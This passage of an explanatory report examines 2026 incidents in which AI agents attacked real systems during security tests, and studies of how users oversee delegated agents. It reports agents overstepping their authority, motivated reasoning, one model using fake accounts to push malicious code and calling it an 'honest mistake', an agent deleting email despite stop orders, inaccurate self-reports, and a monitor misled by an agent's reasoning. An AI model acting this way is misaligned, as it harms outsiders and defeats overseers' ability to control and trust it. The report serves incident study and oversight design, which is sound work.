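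The figure then jumped back to about 40% after a compaction, in which the program running the agent replaces a long history with a summary. The compaction didn't change whether the internet was real, so the model's answers evidently depended on how its history was presented as well as on the evidence.

When Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers, compared with 13% otherwise. This suggests that it held back some concerns when it expected people to see them. But the offer of privacy may also have led it to think there was something to confess, and Anthropic doesn't consider the effect large.

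When the model acknowledged some chance of harm, the investigators asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it then answered that its surroundings were certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it gave a 5% chance that its target was real, then called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2% at most. Anthropic argues that two contradictory answers can't both be honest reports of what a model believes. They could be if the model changed its mind between them, but asking why it was taking a risk gave it no new evidence that the risk was smaller.

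The main limitation is that answers depend on how the question is worded. A general question such as "What's going on?" often got a different answer than a direct question about whether the model was connected to the real internet.

### Resampling edited transcripts

Anthropic's third method, resampling, applies the counterfactual replay described earlier to the model's beliefs. The investigators edited the transcript to make the internet look more real or more obviously fake, for instance by changing certificate details, and had the model continue from there. They did this at two points, when the model was only exploring and when it was about to commit to publishing the package.

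At the second point, with evidence of realism, Mythos 5 said its target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside its sandbox in about 45%. At the earlier point, too, neither kind of evidence significantly changed what it did. These results are hard to reconcile with the July explanation. If Mythos 5 had attacked because it believed the target was fake, doubting that belief should have made it attack less often.

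An investigator could test the plumber's payment in the same way. Suppose the agent wrote that the change of bank details looked routine. The investigator could add signs of fraud to the second email and rerun the agent. If the agent expressed more suspicion but paid just as often, its stated belief that the change was routine would not explain the payment.

One edit did stop Mythos 5 from publishing the package by its original route. Anthropic added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet. In 22% of reruns, though, the model looked for a simulated place to publish the package instead. Whether its target was real therefore made some difference to the model, but the model would stop only when nearly certain of this. This behavior can fairly be called reckless. The harm to outsiders was a side effect of getting the flag, like the loss of Alice's car in Ward and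 colleagues' example.

The model also seemed to continue partly because it had already started. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how many of the model's own turns came between the reminder and the next action:

| Position of the reminder | Reruns in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| Last thing in the context | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
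| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. The effect makes a motive harder to identify, because a model may continue an attack without believing the attack is allowed or reconsidering the harm. It also means that where investigators place an edit can matter as much as its content.

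Resampling has other weaknesses. In the longer reruns, a Claude model invented the tool results, which may not match what the real systems would have returned. The reruns also begin partway through a transcript that already contains bad behaviour, so the model may just be continuing it. Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. This is slightly surprising, given that the model's own words had misled Anthropic in July.

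### Looking inside the model

The fourth method examined the model's internal activity with two interpretability tools. One, the template lens, measures how closely that activity resembles the activity that usually precedes a particular word. When Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, it wrote no hedges such as "perhaps" and "probably", but the lens detected such words at 11.6% of positions in the text, compared with 8.2% in a matched sample.

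The other tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns internal activity into a written description. Anthropic applied it to 234 actions where the model had explicitly described its environment as simulated. In 44 of these (19%), the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. The tool also produced stable descriptions of rationalisation for 4% of the follow-up answers in which the model said its actions were harmless.

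These results are weak evidence that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't express. The autoencoder can produce false descriptions, and even an accurate one, such as "building a justification for continuing", may mean only that the model was writing an argument for continuing, which is already clear from the text. Anthropic regards the results as inconclusive on their own, and it found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

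### Three attacks with different explanations

The other two incidents looked similar from outside, but the investigators reached different conclusions about them. One involved an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5, and the other involved Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target.

| Model | How it described its target | What usually failed to stop it in reruns | What stopped it in reruns |
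|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Simulated | Signs that the internet was real | A flat statement that the host was real |
| Internal research model | Part of a replica of the internet | Recognising a real company's name | Reasoning that began by stating the target was real |
| Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | A record showing that the company was years old | A note from the operator forbidding access |

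Opus 4.7 knew that it was dealing with a real company and said so in 89% of its answers, but it also said in 75% of answers that it had authorisation. Evidence that the company was real therefore made no difference, but a banner saying that access was not permitted reduced the share of reruns in which the model touched the company's systems from 69% to 23%. When Anthropic asked who had given permission, the model always admitted that nobody had. This looks more like a mistake about permission than a decision to ignore the rules. If so, the mistake was careless, because the model questioned its authorisation in only 1.5% of reruns.

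The internal model was more careful, spending about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real after the exercise shut down its assigned target, but it wrongly concluded that the internet was a replica. It labelled 31% of the evidence from this period as signs of a real system. A separate copy, shown the same items one at a time, labelled 66% that way. Unlike Mythos 5, the internal model readily admitted this bias when questioned.

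In the original run, the internal model recognised that it was attacking a real company and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the reruns. Someone who read only the original transcript could therefore wrongly conclude that the model would reliably do the right thing once it knew the facts. The good outcome may have been luck, although a model with many chances to stop might eventually do so.

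Part of the problem was that the model had no approved way to give up. When Anthropic told it that it could end an impossible task without penalty, it quit in every rerun within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task but the command failed. It tried to quit seven more times during the run, and it also attacked a third party. Attacking outsiders does not seem to have been a goal in itself for either model.

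### The AI Security Institute's investigation

Mythos 5 was also responsible for most of the damage-seeking behaviour in a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which had deliberately given the agents internet access. In August, UK AISI reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

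This run shows the risk of taking an agent's explanations at face value. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when a reviewer objected to the code, the model called the problem an "honest mistake", appeared to correct it, and then tried to add the malicious code again.

In August, the institute's researchers did not yet know when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world, as Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). They published a fuller investigation in October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The agent receives a summary after a compaction. The researchers edited the summary from just before the model submitted its malicious code, then let the model continue in a simulated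 environment. This kept the facts where the agent would normally find its own notes.

The original summary described real people as "personas" and parts of the environment as a "sim", so the researchers first made the wording neutral. They then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly when asked whether an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

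With so few runs, the true rate in that last test could be from about 3% to 31%. The researchers also counted preparing an attack as continuing it. They point out that a prohibition would normally come from the user or the system prompt, either of which might carry more weight than a summary. Even so, confusion about whether the maintainer was real can't easily explain why the attacks continued after 16 clarifications.

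### Reasoning towards a convenient conclusion

Järviniemi and colleagues then identified 15 kinds of invalid argument that Mythos 5 used to claim that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, the model cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was part of the exercise, although many human programmers keep such files. In 34%, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so this route must be the intended one. This assumes what the model was trying to prove. In 12%, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of simulation, although the year was in fact 2026.

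All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, and think the motive was probably to complete the task. The one-sidedness is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer really was human, so a model arguing that the maintainer was human had plenty of valid evidence and little need for bad arguments. It is more persuasive that Mythos 5 used more invalid arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

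Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. But the result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

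These models did not necessarily know they were doing harm, since they may not have considered it while working. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks.

Biased reasoning is therefore not clearly a mistake or clearly misalignment. The model recognises the harm in one setting, but in another it convinces itself there is none or never considers it. Both Anthropic and UK AISI treat this as an alignment failure even without proof that the model was lying. That seems reasonable, because a model that had simply misread the evidence should have changed course when the evidence became clearer, but Mythos 5 often changed its answers and still continued the attack.

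### Better training or awareness of being tested

Newer Claude models behaved much better than Mythos 5 when investigators recreated these situations. Järviniemi and colleagues ran models through 100 simulated security exercises and counted attempts to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Anthropic built its own exercises, which models could solve only by going out of scope, and counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or deceiving a person.

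| Model | UK AISI: tried to deliver malicious code | Anthropic: any severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | – |

Anthropic's figures are higher partly because it counted more kinds of action and its automated tester tried to provoke them. Both columns show a large improvement after Mythos 5, and there are two main explanations.

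The first is better training. While developing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained a version on tasks designed to teach appropriate boundaries. Some of these tasks were impossible, and on those the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. Anthropic released a version without this training, because employees found it more usable and there was weak evidence that the training made the model lazy. It now considers that decision a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a checkpoint from partway through Mythos 5's training and trained it further with more of these tasks. The resulting model had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning, compared with 4 for the released model, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better.

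The second explanation is that newer models are better at recognising alignment tests and behave well because of it. In 2% of UK AISI's runs, Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Newer Claude models mentioned this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic's training experiment is good evidence that training can reduce biased reasoning, because it compares two versions of the same model on the same scenarios. But the extra training could also have helped the model recognise such scenarios, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement in later models came from this kind of training.

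A different kind of awareness can make models look worse, because a model that correctly recognises that its surroundings are simulated may do things it would not do to real people. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of UK AISI's runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% result may overstate what it would do outside a simulation. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only when they had correctly stated that the environment was simulated.

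Investigators can't dismiss a model's behaviour because it claimed to be in a simulation, since models also make this claim when it is false. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often a model indicated that it was in a simulation during real internal use. Anthropic suspects that training contributes to the error, because much of it takes place in simulations and a model may have learned to assume it is in one when unsure.

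A low attack rate can also reflect obstacles in the environment. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't complete an attack in UK AISI's exercises, their main stated reason was that it was impractical. For Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and some others, the main stated reason was that it would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5's score of 0% is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's because GPT-5.5 might attack more often if attacking were easier.

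### A monitor that believed the agent

The reasoning that misled Anthropic in July could also mislead automated monitors. Anthropic tested a monitor that reviews transcripts afterward for sabotage and extreme recklessness. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident and would probably have missed the case. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left the user's messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

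The monitor had to decide whether the agent was attacking real systems or doing a permitted exercise. Mythos 5 repeatedly gave an answer in its reasoning, and the monitor accepted it. This can happen even when an agent isn't trying to deceive anyone, because it only needs to have persuaded itself or to have written as if it had.

Hiding the reasoning can also remove useful evidence. The same monitor would have flagged the internal model's attack, but mostly because that model eventually noticed the harm and wrote about it. Without those remarks, the harm was hard to detect from the record. The classifier in Claude Code, which doesn't read the agent's prose, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's, perhaps because that run looked like an ordinary security exercise.

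A monitor could instead judge a transcript both with and without the agent's reasoning, and treat a large disagreement between the two judgments as a warning sign. This would have caught the Mythos 5 case. It would also cause more false alarms, since an agent's reasoning often truthfully explains an action that looks suspicious by itself.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

That summer, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report in August, and researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, published a brief independent investigation. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says that OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, whereas Anthropic had connected its models to the internet by accident and UK AISI had done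 so on purpose. He thinks the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the agents.

Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack to test whether its models would be willing to do the same. Anthropic made the technical steps easy and told the model that exploiting an unrelated vulnerability would not count. The model couldn't complete the task honestly and could reach the flag only by going through a simulated Hugging Face. A model that did this would break an explicit rule, so uncertainty about the task's scope would be a poor excuse.

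None of the production models attacked, including Mythos 5. But Anthropic had deliberately trained one version of Opus 4.8 to be more willing to exploit flaws in how tasks are graded, and that version attacked in 38% of runs. This suggests that such training can make a model more willing to cross explicit boundaries. It doesn't establish why OpenAI's agents acted as they did, since they were different models in a more complicated situation. Mythos 5 behaved well here after doing poorly elsewhere, which also shows how difficult it is to predict a model's conduct from one scenario to the next.

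### What a case report can establish

A single well-documented case can show that a safeguard has a gap. Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. Its pre-release tests did not reveal misalignment this severe. It has since added such exercises, but it can't know which other situations its tests are missing.

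A case report is much less useful for estimating how often something happens. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident. Its second search covered roughly 481 million and found no other cases as serious. But *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), also from Anthropic, reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs in that test. The behaviour was therefore very rare across everything Anthropic searched but common in one test. Neither figure measures the risk when an agent is doing office work and hasn't been asked to hack anything.

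Investigators can also identify what affected a model's decision without finding out how the model developed that tendency. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that let them finish their tasks, but they didn't have the training data to test this. Anthropic had the data and found mildly biased reasoning in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes for several models. If training were directly rewarding this reasoning, one would expect the rate to rise during training, but it didn't. Anthropic found no single root cause.

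The two investigations reached conclusions that support each other, but they were not fully independent. The teams shared findings while they worked, and both used AI models to classify much of the evidence. Anthropic was also investigating its own product, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. Anthropic has published the transcript of Mythos 5's attack on the software repository so that others can check its interpretation. METR is reviewing both sets of incidents.

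## Checking the inference against the user's own picture of the task

In the 2026 incidents, it was clear that none of the people running the tests wanted an agent to attack a stranger. With everyday errands, working out what the user wants is often the hard part. Someone who writes "pay the plumber's invoice in my inbox" has more in mind than the sentence says. They may know that the plumber is about to change banks, want to see any bill over £300 before it's paid, or assume that the agent will use the same account as last time. An agent can do exactly what the user wrote and still do something the user would have stopped. The judge models described earlier compare an action with the written request, so they can't detect a conflict with an unwritten limit.

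### What requests leave out

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they went four times a year. Ticket prices varied by day. Of the three participants who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest price and one the weekend price. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay less, and only two participants noticed.

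The participants hadn't considered which price to use until they saw the prices on the screen. They weren't withholding anything from the request, since the researchers had written it. Several participants also changed their goals as they went, for instance by adding dishes to a food order after seeing the menu. So part of a user's picture of the task may not exist yet when the agent starts work.

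### How often agents exceed their authority

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents do things their users never authorised. (This team, mainly from Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon universities, is not the one behind AgentSentry.) They define an agent's authority separately for each task, in what they call an authorization contract:

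*A* = (*I*, *C*, *O*)

Here *I* is the user's instruction, *C* lists what would count as completing it, and *O* lists particular actions that fall outside it. An agent exceeds its authority if it takes any action in *O*, whether or not it finishes the task or causes harm. In one example, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but it also uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code. The user had only given it permission to read the forum.

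The researchers collected 44 documented cases of agents overstepping and expanded them into 286 tasks in simulated environments. Every task has a legitimate solution, and no technical barrier prevents the forbidden action. Each task contains some pressure to overstep, such as a vague instruction, an expired instruction that still looks valid, or a tempting shortcut. In 118 tasks, the pressure is malicious planted text. The researchers ran four models (Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash) on every task, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs.

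Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model and program, and overall it was almost the same with more reasoning (19.1%) as with less (19.3%). In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious ones (17.6%). An investigator therefore can't assume that somebody tricked an agent just because it exceeded its authority.

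Zhang and colleagues suggest that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one of them. That goes further than their evidence, because they built every task around a known temptation, and most delegated tasks contain none. But they counted only the actions listed in *O*, so they may have missed other oversteps.

The researchers also set the boundary themselves, and people can disagree about where it lies. In one run, a user asked an AI agent to send some performance dates to a booking agent, and the AI agent also included the venue, city and ticket tier. A human reviewer thought this went too far and the judge model treated the extra details as useful context, but only the user could settle the disagreement.

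### The deleted email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but on her real one the agent began deleting messages. Willison describes a screenshot of her writing "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" a minute later and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, as the agent continued. She had to run to her computer to stop it.

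Yue says her real inbox was so large that it triggered a compaction, and the summary left out her instruction. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also attributes this explanation to her. She had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she thought she might have missed one and hadn't worked that part out.

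If Yue is right, the first deletions were a mistake, because the context no longer contained an instruction to wait. Her stop messages are harder to explain this way, since she sent them after the deletions had begun. An investigator would need the log to find out whether the program passed those messages to the model while the model was still working.

Yue later asked the agent if it remembered her order to wait for approval before doing anything. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), it answered, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". Her question had just restated the rule, so the answer doesn't establish misalignment, even though it reads like an admission. An agent that had lost the rule could have given the same answer as one that had kept the rule and ignored it. The investigator could learn more by replaying the task with her order put back into the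 compacted context and checking whether the agent still deleted anything.

Unlike the aquarium's visitors, Yue had written down her limit. A program that kept her original message outside the agent's context and checked each deletion against it could have stopped the first deletion. The rest of this section covers limits and facts that aren't in any stored message, so somebody has to ask the user about them.

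### Before the task: plans and standing rules

Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. They found that the developers set limits and plan with the agent before it starts, watch it while it works, and review the result.

Approving a plan seems like the easiest check, since the agent hasn't acted yet. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent built on GPT-3.5. The agent drew up plans for six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency or setting an alarm. Three plans were sound and three were flawed. About half the participants could edit the plans, and all of them had to say whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result.

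Among participants who couldn't edit, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan and 81% to 97% trusted each sound one, so their approval gave almost no information about whether a plan was sound. Some of the flaws were hard to spot. For example, the currency plan put two transactions into one step, and participants had to remember from a tutorial that the program could carry out only one action per step.

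Editing raised the success rate on the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%, but people also damaged correct plans. The alarm task was completed correctly in 89% to 95% of cases when nobody could edit the plan, and in 75% to 82% when participants could.

Planning may still help in another way, by reducing the number of problematic actions an agent takes. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise a web agent under four different arrangements. The agent took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based arrangements, but these did not give participants as large an advantage in correcting such actions once they were visible.

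A user can also approve kinds of action in advance instead of a particular plan. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven were actions that went beyond the tasks, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group approved every action individually. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and asked about the rest. A third group wrote rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

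| Who decided | Out-of-task actions blocked | Out-of-task actions approved when the program asked |
|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 60% | 40% |
| A model, then the user | 54% | 46% |
| The user's own rules, then the user | 40% | 67% |

People who wrote their own rules got the least protection from them. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they were asked about most decisions later and usually said yes. The 67% partly reflects selection, because people who had chosen "never" didn't see those prompts. But the 40% in the same row includes everything the "never" rules blocked, so selection can't explain that figure. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control.

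Approving an out-of-task action isn't always an error, since users may extend an agent's authority. Nearly everyone let the agent telephone the airport to confirm a flight, and some may have been glad of it. A more telling result is that participants approved 24 of the 56 prompts in the third group about actions they themselves had said, before the simulated day began, the agent should never take. They may have changed their minds or not been paying attention, and no real money or data was at stake.

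For the plumber's invoice, the plan would be to find the invoice, read the bank details and pay. The user would rightly approve it. The plan can't mention the second email because the agent hasn't opened it yet. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues make the general point that many of an agent's assumptions arise at moments nobody can foresee during planning.

### During the task: questions and confirmations

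An agent that meets something unexpected can ask about it. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents could message a simulated user, and in 31.8% of runs they did so before finishing. They exceeded their authority in 14.0% of those runs and 21.6% of the others. The difference persisted after the researchers adjusted for the model, the program, the reasoning effort and the type of task, though this doesn't prove that asking caused it. The simulated user was also an ideal one who always knew what they wanted and refused anything in *O*, while the people in Yan's study were much more obliging.

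How much an agent gains from asking the user questions depends on what the request left unclear. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that if agents got the information they asked for, their success rate would rise by about 15 percentage points on requests with an unclear or missing goal. On requests with an unclear or missing constraint, completion would rise by only 1.2 points and compliance with the constraint by 4.5. These small gains are discouraging because unstated limits are a large part of the difference between a request and the user's picture of the task. Perhaps agents seldom ask about a limit when nothing suggests that it exists.

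*LHAW* (2026) adds that vague wording can do more damage than leaving a detail out entirely. Agents may notice a missing detail and ask for it, but they often make a confident wrong guess about a phrase like "the file". The plumber's invoice is worse than either, because the request contains no account number but the agent finds one in the inbox, so it never notices that anything is missing.

Agents also often ask about requirements the user has already stated. Of the 609 questions that agents put to simulated users in *PersonaCUABench* (2026), 53% did this, and only 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out. On tasks that involved finding information, only two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, asked anything in more than 5% of runs. When a question did concern a missing requirement in these tasks, the agent went on to meet that requirement in only 10 of 33 cases. The simulated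 users were partly to blame, as 78% of their answers added details that weren't in the task.

Training can improve an agent's judgement about when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and decided correctly whether to ask on 84% of vague and clear instructions combined. But *Asking What Matters* (2026), which studies software tasks, warns that excess questions can waste the user's effort and fill the context with irrelevant answers. Real users of Magentic-UI liked its clarifying questions and wanted more of them, preferably all in one interruption.

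A request for confirmation is simpler, because the agent has already chosen an action and the user only has to answer yes or no. Claude Code users accepted 93% of such requests. In Yan's study, the people who had to approve every action spent 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each. Eight seconds is long enough to read a sentence, so careless clicking may not fully explain why they let through 40% of the out-of-task actions.

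Some users simply watch the agent work. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents on web pages designed to manipulate visitors. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the tricks when they supervised an agent. They often stopped the agent because it did something unexpected, without having identified the trick. But they paid less attention to the rest of the page, and thirteen of them said they had to guess the intent behind the agent's choices.

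### What to ask about the invoice

Asking the user a question helps only if the answer is likely to differ between the cases the question is meant to distinguish. Suppose the program running the agent prompts the user with "Approve payment of £400?" The user wanted the bill paid and the bill is for £400, so the user will say yes whether the second email is honest, forged or misread.

Suppose it asks instead, "This email changes the plumber's bank details; did you expect that?" The user may remember the plumber mentioning a new bank, which is a fact that neither the agent nor a judge model could find in the inbox. The value of each question follows from Bayes' rule:

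odds of forgery after the answer = odds before × *P*(answer | forged) / *P*(answer | honest)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of such emails are forgeries, which is odds of 1 to 19. If 98% of users approve the £400 whether or not the email is forged, the ratio is 1 and a yes leaves the chance of forgery at 5%. Suppose also that 60% of users say yes to the second question, whether they expected the change, when the email is honest, and 2% say yes when it is forged. A yes then cuts the chance of forgery to about 0.2%, and a no raises it to about 11%. A no is far from proof of forgery, because plenty of honest firms change banks without warning anybody, but it is a good reason to telephone before paying.

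The agent still needs to word the question carefully. If the email is honest but the new account applies only from next month, the user will say yes because they did expect the change, and the agent will pay the wrong account. Showing the relevant sentence of the email with the question would give the user a chance to see the date. A user who has already read a forged email may also expect the new account only because of that email. The agent could ask, "Has the plumber told you about this in person or by phone?", which is harder for a fraudster to prepare for.

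### After the task: reviewing what happened

A review comes too late to prevent the payment, but by then the log contains everything the agent read. Users could compare all of it with what they had in mind, though in practice they miss a lot.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills programming tasks to complete with an agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it visibly failed an automatic check, and sometimes it passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. Participants readily caught the visible failures but missed 43 of the 71 hidden defects, even though the researchers had warned everyone that the check covered only basic functions. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

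More skilled programmers did better than the rest, but people who often delegated work to agents did not. Participants seemed to pay closer attention after a visible failure, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct piece of code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display to help people review an agent's work. Twelve people judged whether the agent's answers were right, using either the existing record of its steps or the new display, which also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They were correct 73% of the time with the existing display and 77% with the new one, a difference that means little in so small a study. They found errors faster with the new display, but when they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence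 averaged 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the existing display.

An earlier experiment by the same team, also with 12 people, compared three summaries of an agent's work. Participants identified 39% of wrong answers from a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% from a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the gap is only suggestive, but it fits the participants' explanations. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. This suggests that people could also miss manipulated actions, in which an agent can reason well from a false fact.

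A more promising review would show the user which input led to the action and ask whether that was what they meant. Replay could identify the second email as the source of the account number, and the program could then display that email beside the payment. Neither team tested this. The lists of assumptions are the closest to this approach, and some participants used them to find errors.

The user's answer would need interpreting too. "That isn't what I meant" may describe what the user wanted when they made the request, or what they want now that they have seen the result. After a fraud, almost anyone would say they never wanted to pay the new account. Something the user wrote beforehand, such as a text to the plumber about the new bank, would be better evidence of what they originally had in mind.

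### Tired users and unreliable summaries

All these checks use up the user's attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as a limited resource and argues that sending people too many decisions can make an agent less safe. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the user with harmless requests before sending a harmful one. Users also become less attentive when an agent performs well. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) tended to become less involved as their confidence in an agent grew. If a forged invoice arrives after fifty honest ones, the user will have mostly stopped checking.

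The user may also be reading the agent's own account of what it did. In one Magentic-UI session, a participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes. The agent's log listed three items in the basket and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. The improved display had the same weakness because it put a green tick beside a requirement even when the agent had wrongly recorded it as met. The researchers suspect these ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence.

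A program can avoid this by building the summary from the tool calls and the bank's records instead of the agent's prose. For the invoice, the summary might read: "This sends £400 to an account you have never paid. The account number appears in an email received on Tuesday, not on the invoice." An agent that suspected fraud and wanted to finish anyway could not leave this out. But if a fraudster wrote the email, quoting it at length would give them another chance to persuade the user.

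Designers can save users' attention by asking only about the steps that need it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends confirmation when a step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope of the task, and drafts or trial runs where possible. Yan suggests that after repeated approvals for the same recipient, a program could propose a rule that lets it pay that recipient without asking, while it still asks about new ones. The user would then see a prompt for a payment to the plumber's new account but not for payments to the old one. Users are more likely to read a warning that appears twice a year than one that appears twenty times a day. The prompt would also make a hidden problem visible, and visible problems are the kind that Dissanayake's participants caught.

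No warning of this sort can cover a limit that exists only in the user's head. If the user meant to hold back £50 for a repair the plumber never finished, nothing in the log or the bank's records would give anyone a reason to ask about it. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. A bank transfer may be hard to reverse once sent, but the agent could schedule it for the evening and tell the user the amount and the payee, giving the user a few hours to remember the repair.
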